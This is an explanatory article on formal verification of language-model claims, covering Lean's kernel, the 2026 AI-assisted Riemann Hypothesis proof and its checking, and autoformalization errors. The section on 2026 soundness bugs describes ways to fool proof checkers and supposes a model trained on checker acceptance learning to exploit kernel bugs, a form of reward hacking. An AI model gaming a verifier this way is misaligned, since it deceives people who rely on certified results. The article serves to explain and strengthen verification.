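# Formal verification of language model claims and the limits of an arbiter of truth

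## What it would mean to certify a claim

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, written so exactly that a computer can check every step, to establish that a statement holds or that a program does what its makers intended. Engineers have long applied it to avionics and medical devices. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, instead generate text from statistical patterns in their training data, and some of that text is fluent but false. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods for Trustworthy AI*, trace the errors to models that "optimize for likelihood rather than truth or logical consistency", and propose joining the two technologies. A formal checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it comes with a valid proof, would then check the model's claims before they reached the reader. How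 many of those claims could it certify? A more ambitious idea is an arbiter of truth, a person, body or system whose verdict on any claim people treat as settling it.

Imagine that the owner of a small web shop puts several questions to a language model at once and receives this answer:

> The sum of two odd numbers is even. This function sorts a list. The customer is owed a refund under the attached policy. The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. The minimum-wage rise cost many jobs.

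Each of the five sentences is a claim because it states that something is so. All are worded with the same confidence, and their grammar doesn't show that they need different kinds of support.

### What a verdict can rest on

Software testers face a small version of this problem when they decide whether a program's output is right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models help with that decision. They suggest asking what one would cite to defend any given verdict. Two verdicts can look identical even though one is based on a written description of the program's behaviour and the other only on what the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies used no such description.

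A proof can certify the claim about the sum of two odd numbers. It can also certify the claim about the sorting function, once somebody has written down what sorting means and what each instruction in the programming language does. The Eiffel Tower's height of 330 metres can't be derived from definitions. Somebody had to measure it, and a reader who doubts the figure must check the measurement or a record of it. The refund claim needs both kinds of support, because the policy supplies rules to reason from and the date of purchase is in a sales record.

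Employment figures are relevant to the last claim, about the minimum wage, but to judge it someone also has to estimate how many jobs there would have been without the increase and decide how many count as "many". Competent economists can agree on the figures and disagree on both points, so the verdict depends on judgment.

Truth, provability and evidence are different, though people often confuse them. A claim is true if things are as it states. It is provable if it follows from stated premises by fixed rules. Evidence makes a claim more or less credible without necessarily settling it. If a shop's record has the wrong purchase date, a valid proof based on it may conclude that a customer is owed a refund when they are not. A function that has correctly sorted a million test lists may still fail on the empty list, because the tests are strong evidence that it works but not a proof. The Tower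 had an exact height before anyone had proof or evidence of what it was.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) makes a related distinction, from an engineering perspective, between computational and semantic verification. Computational verification establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the system's inputs, for example that the weighted coverage of the claims in an answer is exactly 82.3%. Semantic verification would establish that a diagnosis is correct or a legal brief is sound. That would require formalizing the world, which Koomullil does not attempt.

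### Premises, proofs and certificates

A formal statement is a claim in a language whose grammar and rules of inference leave nothing to interpretation. English is not such a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which a reader can group in two ways with different meanings. In a formal language, the writer must use brackets to show which grouping is meant.

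The first sentence of the model's answer becomes the statement that for all integers a and b, if a and b are odd, then a + b is even. Proving it requires definitions. An integer is even if it equals 2k for some integer k, and odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some integer k. If a and b are odd, then there are integers j and k with a = 2j + 1 and b = 2k + 1. Their sum is 2j + 2k + 2, which equals 2(j + k + 1). Since j + k + 1 is an integer, a + b is even by definition.

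A proof is a chain of lines, each of which is a premise, is a definition, or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A premise is anything the proof assumes without proving, which here means the ordinary laws of arithmetic that permit regrouping and factoring. A certificate is any data that lets a checker confirm an answer without having to find it, and a proof is one kind of certificate.

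Changing a definition can change the result. If "even" meant "divisible by four", the sentence would be false, since 1 + 1 = 2. So the proof certifies a conditional statement, that if these premises and definitions hold, the conclusion follows. Logicians write this as Γ ⊢ φ, where Γ is the list of premises and φ is the conclusion. Even the most advanced theorem has this form. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers the kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every inference, which accepts or rejects a proof based on whether it is correct relative to the library and the axioms.

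The five sentences all fit the form, with very uneven results.

| Claim | If these hold | A checker can certify |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of two odd numbers is even | The laws of integer arithmetic; the definitions of odd and even | That a + b is even for all odd a and b |
| This function sorts a list | The rules of the programming language; a definition of sorting (same items, ascending order) | That the function returns a sorted version of every list |
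| The customer is owed a refund | The policy's clauses as formal rules; the dates in the sales record | That the rules entitle this customer to a refund |
| The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall | A record with that figure; the assumption that the record is right | That the height is 330 metres, which repeats the premise |
| The minimum-wage rise cost many jobs | An economic model; a data set; a threshold for "many" | That the model and data put the losses above the threshold |

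The certificate in the fourth row is valid but almost useless, because anyone who doubted the claim will also doubt the premise. In the fifth row, the economists still have the same disagreement, but it is now about the premises instead of the conclusion.

A formal version of a problem can also omit premises. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request to find a meeting day for three people, one of whom, Alex, is free only on Tuesday or Thursday. The model's first formal version required each person to be free on at least one of the days they had named, but did not say that they were unavailable on the other days. A solver working from those premises could have chosen Wednesday without making a logical error.

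Pollack's *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) is explicitly about derivability, not truth. It splits belief in a formal result into two questions. A machine can answer the first, which is whether the supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system. Pollack argues that no machine can answer the second, which is whether the theorem means what people claim it means, because one side of that comparison is in ordinary language. A reader can skip the proof, however long, but still has to read the theorem, the outstanding assumptions and every definition on which the theorem depends.

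In the Stanford Encyclopedia's terms, an argument is valid if no interpretation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. A set of rules is sound if every argument it can derive is valid, and complete if it can derive every valid argument. A sound checker therefore never accepts a statement that does not follow from the premises. "Complete" can also mean that every true statement has a proof. Gödel showed in 1931 that this is impossible for arithmetic with any consistent set of axioms that a program can list.

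In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) describe soundness as no false positives and completeness as no false negatives, and their work at Amazon Web Services shows why soundness matters more. Their method chooses a formula to represent a security rule by asking a language model many small questions about logical consequence. A wrong "yes" from the model can let a violation through, but they prove that a wrong "no" leaves a formula that is still safe to enforce, though stricter than necessary.

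### Why checking can be easier than finding

Testing by hand whether 8,051 is prime takes a while, because it means trying one divisor after another. Someone who is told that 83 divides it can confirm that it isn't prime with one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8,051.

*The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) uses composite numbers to introduce a checking relation. The relation R(a, b) holds when 1 < b < a and b divides a, so the divisor b is a certificate that a is composite. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every instance w with the answer "yes", and no other, has a certificate y that passes the check. The length of y must be at most |w|^k for some fixed k, and the check must run in time polynomial in the length of its input. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with a fast check can also be solved quickly. Most complexity theorists believe the answer is no. Similarly,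 a computer can check a formal proof in time polynomial in its length, but finding the proof may require an enormous search.

A recent case had both parts. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, and specialists in proof-checking software confirmed it the day after its release.

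This gap between finding and checking means that one has to trust the checker but not the finder. A valid proof is valid even if whoever found it was careless or dishonest. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk's point that a proof may run to several megabytes while the program that verifies it stays small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes proof-carrying code, a computer security application in which an untrusted supplier sends a program with a proof that it is safe to run. The recipient relies on a checker rather than the supplier's reputation. A bug in the checker is therefore a security hole, so the checker has to be small and readable.

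A language model can act as the supplier. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a model proposes certificates, and the system accepts one only after an automatic solver or the kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has confirmed every condition. The statements to prove stay fixed, so the model cannot succeed by proving something easier.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, use Sudoku to argue that even a highly accurate model would still need a checker. SATNet, a neural network from 2019, solved 98.3% of test puzzles that resembled its training puzzles, but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in at the start. One old and specialised network proves little about today's models, but the argument does not depend on the error rate. Accuracy is an average over many answers, so even if a model is 99.9% accurate, users cannot tell from that figure whether a particular solution is wrong.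 They can tell by checking the solution against the rules of Sudoku.

Some authors call a formal checker an oracle, but the word has several meanings and implies infallibility only in complexity theory. There, an oracle is an imaginary device defined to answer every question of a certain type correctly, including questions no program could decide. In software testing, an oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. On blockchains, it is a service that feeds outside data, such as a price, to programs that cannot fetch the data themselves. *BEAVER* (2025), a work on verifying language models, uses the word for any deterministic test that returns true or false for a complete response.

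### Proved, refuted and not proved

When a checker rejects a proof, the claim may still be true. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) makes this point about programs that deliver a certificate with each answer. If the check fails, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right and only the certificate bad. The user should distrust the answer but can't tell from the failed check whether it is wrong.

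Refuting a claim requires a proof of its negation, which needs its own certificate. One of McConnell and colleagues' examples amounts to asking whether a host can divide guests between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. A list of who goes where certifies "yes", while a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next, certifies "no", because alternating rooms around the ring always puts two enemies together. A host who has found neither the list nor the ring does not yet have an answer.

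A claim can receive one of three verdicts: proved, refuted, or not proved either way. If the premises are consistent, a sound checker will never accept proofs of both a claim and its negation. But classical logic can derive anything from contradictory premises, including both a claim and its negation.

A checker needs the third verdict to be sound. Suppose the shop's policy grants refunds up to day 30, refuses them after day 60 and does not mention the days between, and the customer returns the goods on day 45. Neither "owed" nor "not owed" follows from the policy, so a checker with only those two outputs would have to certify a claim that does not follow from its premises.

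Even when the premises settle a claim, finding a proof may be impractical. Cook points to an imbalance between showing that a logical formula can be satisfied and showing that it cannot. An assignment of true and false to the variables that makes the formula true is a short certificate that it can be satisfied. If no such assignment exists, there may be no comparably short certificate of that. A widely held conjecture, that NP differs from coNP, is equivalent to saying that no formal proof system has short proofs for all tautologies, the formulas that are true under every assignment. A checker with a time limit will therefore sometimes have to return "not proved" for claims that do follow from the premises.

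"Refuted" and "not proved" are easier to confuse when claims are checked against evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it against sources, labels each claim supported, refuted or insufficient. It uses "refuted" only when a positive statement in the evidence contradicts the claim. Without that rule, a naive judge counts every gap in the evidence as an error and overstates the rate of false claims. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also separates "unverified" from "refuted", but it gives each intermediate claim the weakest status among the claims it depends on, so a step that depends on a refuted claim also counts as refuted. Logically, this goes too far, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad.

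*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defines "refute" more broadly than *LLMpedia* does, including claims for which a thorough search finds no support. A claim that the sources never mention could therefore be labeled "insufficient" under *LLMpedia*'s rule and "refute" under this one. The broader definition is defensible in a field so well studied that a true claim would have some support in the literature. But counting a lack of support as refutation assumes that the search would have found support if any existed, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

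## How a proof checker works and where it has failed

A sound checker certifies only claims that follow from their premises, but in practice checkers are software and can have bugs. Lean, the proof assistant in which Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, had two serious bugs in July 2026 alone. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the non-profit Lean FRO, formed in 2023, now develops it.

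### Checking the proof about odd numbers

Programmers use types, such as "integer" or "text", to classify data. Lean also uses them for logic. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a piece of data of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof that some integer has a certain property pairs one such integer (the witness) with a proof that it has the property. To check a proof, the kernel computes its type and compares that type with the statement.

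For the sentence about odd numbers, the proof has to be a function that takes two integers a and b, with proofs that they are odd, and returns an integer n with a proof that a + b = 2n. The kernel's work comes to four checks:

1. The statement has to make sense. Since a and b are integers, so is a + b, and "even" applies to integers.
2. The proof takes apart its two assumptions. From "a is odd" it gets an integer k and the equation a = 2k + 1, and from "b is odd" an integer m and the equation b = 2m + 1. The kernel confirms that the assumptions really have this form.
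3. The proof gives k + m + 1 as the witness. The kernel confirms that this is an integer and puts it in place of n, which leaves the equation a + b = 2(k + m + 1) to prove.
4. The proof supplies that equation as a chain. Substitution turns a + b into (2k + 1) + (2m + 1), regrouping turns that into 2k + 2m + 2, and factoring gives 2(k + m + 1). Each link cites a law of arithmetic that the library has already proved, and the kernel checks that the law yields exactly this link.

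For example, if a = 7 and b = 11, then k = 3, m = 5 and the witness is 9, which is half of 18. A proof that gave k + m as the witness would fail, because here it would have to show that 18 = 2 × 8.

The kernel requires every step, even the obvious ones. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, defines an even number as one that can be written as r + r, rather than as 2r. A proof that 2(k + m + 1) is even by this definition therefore needs an extra step showing that it equals (k + m + 1) + (k + m + 1).

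People rarely write out such chains. They type a short command, and a large body of automation searches for the chain and passes it to the kernel. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business. A mistake in the automation wastes time, but it can't produce a false theorem as long as the kernel works. De Moura tells audiences, "You don't need to trust me, or my automation." The same is true of a language model that writes proofs, which is why Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, consider Lean's design a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

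### What a working kernel lets through

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a certificate to be reliable. In Lean, it includes the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, the computer, and the axioms. There are also several well-known ways for a file to contain a worthless proof even when the kernel works correctly.

Lean has three standard axioms, and anyone can add more. One standard axiom treats two statements as equal when each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat different objects as the same, as with 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock. The third, the axiom of choice, lets a proof pick a member of any non-empty collection without a rule for picking it. If an author adds the desired conclusion as a fourth axiom, the kernel will correctly accept a one-line proof of it, because the conclusion follows from the premises. Lean has a command that lists every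 axiom a theorem depends on, so anyone who runs it can easily catch the addition.

Lean users write "sorry" where a proof is still missing. Lean prints a warning and accepts the theorem provisionally, so that they can work on other parts. "Sorry" is an axiom that proves any statement, and it appears in the list of axioms a theorem depends on. A single "sorry" in a million lines can leave the final theorem unproven.

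Compiled evaluation is easier to justify. Some proofs require a huge computation, such as checking ten million cases one by one. The kernel can do this, but slowly, so Lean also has a command that compiles the computation into machine code, runs it outside the kernel, and records the answer as an axiom. The answer is probably right, but it now depends on the compiler, which is a far larger program than the kernel. The list of axioms also shows this dependence.

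Hostile code is harder to deal with because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean reads it. Users write their own automation this way, but a dishonest author can use such a program to interfere with Lean itself. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Violeta Hernández recalled that someone once proposed a blockchain system for verified Lean proofs, and other users immediately found various ways to cheat it. She had no doubts about Mathlib, which gets plenty of scrutiny, but regretted that "we can't guarantee this in adversarial situations".

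Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, is the usual defence. It takes a trusted file containing the target theorem and an untrusted file containing the claimed proof. It builds the untrusted file in isolation and exports the proof as plain data that cannot run. It then checks that the theorem and all the definitions it depends on are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Finally, it passes the exported proof to a kernel. Anthropic called comparator "the standard validation tool" in August 2026, when it published an earlier result by Claude related to the Riemann Hypothesis. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists a similar tool, SafeVerify, which the leaderboard of the mathematics benchmark PutnamBench has used to verify some submitted solutions.

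None of this helps if the kernel itself is wrong. Programmers have therefore written other kernels that implement the same logic with separate code, including nanoda, written in the programming language Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. A user who doesn't want to rely on one kernel can check the exported proof with several.

### The Riemann Hypothesis case

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, and returns another. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann Hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays close to a known estimate.

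On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which he distributed in 14 compressed archives. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes the note's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge set the direction, which was to imitate Stepanov's proof of a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Stepanov's argument uses a notion of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude proposed replacing it with a very long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

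An early AFP report, published by Gulf News as *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, noted that no outside expert had yet reviewed the proof and that the announcement came the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Readers therefore had a commercial reason to doubt the claim, and nobody could resolve that doubt by reading the proof, which was 17 million lines long.

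#### Matching the theorem

A proof is useless if it proves the wrong theorem. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes as part of a project on the zeta function and related functions. The statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but every function in Lean must return a value for every input.

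Alpöge proved a formal statement that others had written. Whether a formal statement means what people think it means is a separate problem of translation, but they wrote this one well before anyone had a proof that could have benefited from a mistake in it.

#### What the verifiers checked

On 12 November, eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Xataka lists them: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, it covers essentially the same points. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm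 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof and certifying both the statement and the proof as correct.

Dozens of volunteers compiled the library without errors and got the same proof file, the Slovak news agency TASR reported in *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. The file is 61,570,595,788 bytes, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks, including a rebuild on a machine without a network connection that reproduced the file byte for byte. Everyone who later ran a checker was therefore checking the same proof. The file contains no code that can run, which rules out tampering by a hidden program in Alpöge's source files.

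*Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed the library proves its five main theorems as stated. Sutherland found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof cannot contain "sorry" or compiled evaluation, each of which adds another axiom. He also checked whether the theorem could be used to prove statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which tests that the formal version behaves as it should.

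Several checkers then went through the proof. HeadTopics and Mint report most of the results below, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes the status of the official kernel's check.

| Checker | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | The reference version, in C++ | Accepted every file separately; a run through the complete export was unfinished on 22 November |
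| nanoda | Separate kernel in Rust | Accepted the complete export in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| lean4lean | Separate kernel in Lean | Accepted all 175,187 files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| con-leche | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted the complete export in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | Has a formal proof of its own soundness | Among the checkers that the joint statement names |

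ENTER.CO says nanoda also has a soundness proof, but Mint, which reports the joint statement in more detail, mentions such proofs only for con-leche and con-ron. Mint's version is more plausible because nanoda had a known soundness bug as recently as July.

The organisations that certified the proof also make the tools, so outside checks matter more. Sutherland, who did one such check, told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was approximately zero. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo did a replication and found no errors, according to Techno-Science.

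The library also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians have conjectured the same for much wider families, which the proof does not cover. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis, as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

#### The Clay Institute's position

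The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. It has not declared the problem solved, awarded the prize or ruled out awarding it. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance" but said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". "We haven't decided," he said, as quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

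The institute's website still listed the problem as "Unsolved" on 22 November, but the institute has since moved it to "Active problems". HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行* describes only the start of a review, although its headline presents the move as recognition of the solution. The rules normally require publication in a recognised, peer-reviewed journal, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's board can relax the publication requirement if its scientific advisers recommend it. The rules do not require a computer check, and acceptance by mathematicians has so far usually meant that some of them had read and understood the proof.

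#### A proof that nobody understands

No human yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge himself has admitted that he has not mastered some of the mathematics in it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but also said that nobody understands it. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Many outlets reported its length as 250,000 pages, a figure he later described as a joke.

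Some mathematicians think he shouldn't have released the proof in this state. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "completely outrageous" to publish without full understanding, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain. Neither objection is about whether the proof is correct. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medallist, was "super excited" that the problem had been solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from an AI.

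A computer check can sometimes be a better guarantee of a proof's correctness than experts' understanding of it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% certain. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. The referees could follow the ideas, but they couldn't rule out a mistake somewhere in such a long argument. A kernel applies the same rules mechanically to every line, so its checking doesn't become less thorough as a proof gets longer.

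An unexplained proof is less useful to other mathematicians, though, because they want methods they can apply elsewhere. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London made this point in a WIRED interview, republished by HeadTopics as *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. He expects that mathematicians working together could reduce the argument to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and within weeks Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Rubinstein has already published a draft guide to the methods in Alpöge's proof, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

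### The soundness bugs of 2026

Until such explanations exist, confidence in the theorem depends almost entirely on the checkers, so their record matters. A proof assistant fails most seriously when someone uses it to prove False, a statement that by design has no proof. Anyone who can prove False can also prove any other statement, including both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation.

This happened more than once in 2026. People used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to help find proofs of False in Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly known as Coq. In July the Lean FRO had to repair Lean's kernel twice within a week.

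The repair of 22 July fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of False. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect Comparator, so anyone who had followed the recommended procedure for checking potentially dishonest proofs was safe.

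The bug behind the release of 28 July was worse. Ramana Kumar discovered it and Kiran Gopinathan reported it. Lean users can define data types that refer to themselves inside other types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. The kernel has to check that such a definition is legitimate, but in certain cases its check was incomplete, and a malicious program could use the gap to prove anything. According to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), this worked even against comparator.

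Nanoda did not have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, which someone else had reported and its developers had only just fixed. Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both bugs, so a false proof could get past a user who ran both kernels. Lean and an older version of nanoda both accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that worked this way. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. The file is not evidence against the conjecture, since the same bugs would have allowed a "proof" of it just as well.

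Neither set of release notes mentions a genuine theorem that depended on these bugs. The cases they describe involve deliberate attempts to deceive the checker. This is some reassurance about the existing mathematics in Lean, most of which was written by honest people.

### Whether more kernels multiply safety

The usual argument for running several kernels is that they are unlikely to share a mistake. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes this argument, and Understanding AI adds that Alpöge's proof could only be wrong if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. If a flawed proof has a chance p of passing one kernel and a chance q of passing another, and the kernels' faults are independent, its chance of passing both is p × q. For example, if p and q were each one in ten thousand, the chance would be one in a hundred million, and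 a third kernel of the same quality would make it one in a trillion.

This is a good argument about honest mistakes, because someone who makes an error in a proof has not chosen it to suit a bug in nanoda. The argument is weaker if a person or program searches for a proof that passes. If each random attempt has a one in a hundred million chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred million attempts is about 63%.

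A capable searcher could look for a bug in the first kernel, then for one in the second, and then for a way to combine them in one file, rather than searching at random. The effort of the separate searches would then add up instead of multiplying. The July case showed that the kernels don't need to share a bug. One proof can trigger a different bug in each, though whether this is possible depends on the bugs. The Lean FRO attributed the combined exploit partly to the nature of the bug in its own kernel.

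The searcher does not have to be malicious, either. Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its proof. If one of its millions of attempts exploits a bug, the model gets the same reward as for a valid proof and becomes more likely to exploit the bug again. Hulin's discovery shows that current models can help to find such bugs when a person asks them to. A kernel that the model had no access to during its search gives better evidence than one it could practise on, because the search cannot have selected for the unseen kernel's particular faults. But this advantage is hard to preserve when the checkers' source code is public.

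The verifiers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with five checkers, two of which had soundness proofs, nearly four months after the July repairs. An intentional exploit would also have needed very few lines, since every statement follows immediately from a proof of False. An accidental one could hide deep in a long and genuine-looking argument, but it would have had to get past all five checkers. That is very unlikely, although we can't calculate the likelihood by multiplying five small probabilities.

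If Lean's logic contained a contradiction, correct kernels would agree on a false theorem, however many were used, because they all implement that logic. A proof that a checker cannot accept anything false also addresses this problem, but it relies on assumptions of its own. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something beyond Lean's logic. The proof also covers only the checker's design or source code, so it does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler that produces the running program.

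The Lean developers have responded by repairing bugs quickly and encouraging more kernels. With the release of 28 July, the Lean FRO promised to invest in testing, hardening and further independent checkers. It also runs the Lean Kernel Arena, a website where anyone can submit a kernel. Lean FRO (2026) lists the C++ kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and nanobruijn among the entries, and explains that disagreement between kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". A combined exploit makes the kernels agree, so comparing them would not reveal it. The arena can still help by exposing individual bugs before anyone combines them, and each new kernel is another check that a false proof has to pass.

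In an interview with Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*), de Moura agreed that mathematicians had reason to ask whether Lean has bugs. He pointed out that members of the community had run OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, another Millennium Prize problem, through checkers they had built themselves. People who distrust the Lean FRO can do the same if they can write a kernel or know someone who can.

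Lawrence Paulson, one of the main developers of Isabelle, favours making the kernel smaller. Isabelle uses a design from LCF, a 1970s system, in which "theorem" is a protected data type and only a few functions, one for each basic rule of inference, can create a theorem. HOL Light, a related system, has ten such rules and a kernel of a few hundred lines, which one person can read in an afternoon. Lean's logic is richer and its kernel has to do more, including the check on new data types that failed in July. In HOL Light, ordinary code outside the kernel builds such types from simpler ones, and the kernel rejects the result if that code makes a mistake.

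The July bug is therefore good evidence for Paulson's view, but a smaller kernel has drawbacks. Many mathematicians prefer Lean's richer logic for stating modern mathematics, and they have spent years building Mathlib on it. LCF systems also normally discard a proof once the kernel has checked it, which saves a lot of memory but leaves nothing for a second checker to examine. Lean, by contrast, exported Alpöge's proof to a 61-gigabyte file, which Nanoda and con-leche then checked.

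## Whether the formal statement says what the sentence says

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement it receives, so somebody first has to translate the English sentence into one. Mathematicians had written a formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone had a proof. But most sentences in a chatbot's answer have no formal version, so a language model has to write one. Researchers call this autoformalization. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original sentence.

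### From a sentence to a theorem

Suppose the owner of the web shop asks about her accounts, and the model's answer includes the sentence "Revenue minus costs is never negative." A model that translates this into Lean goes through roughly these steps:

1. It picks a type for each quantity. Amounts of money are whole numbers of cents, so it might pick the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on).
2. It finds the library's definitions of the operations, here subtraction and "at least".
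3. It spells out what the English leaves implicit. "Never" becomes "for all r and c", and any condition that a reader would take for granted has to become a hypothesis.
4. It writes the conclusion, r − c ≥ 0, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
5. It compiles the file. If Lean reports an error, the model changes the statement and tries again.
6. It looks for a proof and passes it to the kernel.

All six steps succeed here, yet the sentence is false for any shop that makes a loss. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and r − c ≥ 0 holds whatever the shop earns and spends. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the model made a mistake in step 1 by choosing natural numbers instead of integers. With integers, 3 − 5 would have been −2 and no proof would exist.

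Lean also defines 1/0 as 0, for the same reason that it gives the zeta function a value at 1. "Some number has a reciprocal equal to zero" is false in ordinary mathematics, but its direct translation into Lean can be proved in one line by using the number 0. These conventions are harmless to people who know them and add conditions such as "x is not zero" where they matter, but a translator who forgets such a condition gets no error message.

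A theorem can also hold only because its hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that every number both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) describe a much less obvious case from their work translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work, into Lean. One entry concerns the points in the complex plane where a function called the Fresnel integral equals zero. It takes the zeros with positive real and imaginary parts, orders them by distance from the origin, and gives a formula for the approximate location of the nth one.

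The Lean version listed the same zeros by increasing real part instead, and no such list can exist. Zeros far from the origin approach the real axis, and a symmetry of the function gives each of them a mirror image equally close to the imaginary axis. Some zeros therefore have arbitrarily small real parts, so none can come first. The hypotheses were contradictory, and the formula followed from them, as any formula would. The file compiled with a complete proof, and every learned judge in the comparison (a language model that decides whether a translation is right) had passed the statement as faithful.

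### How often a compiled statement is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measures how much compilation overstates success. Eight systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

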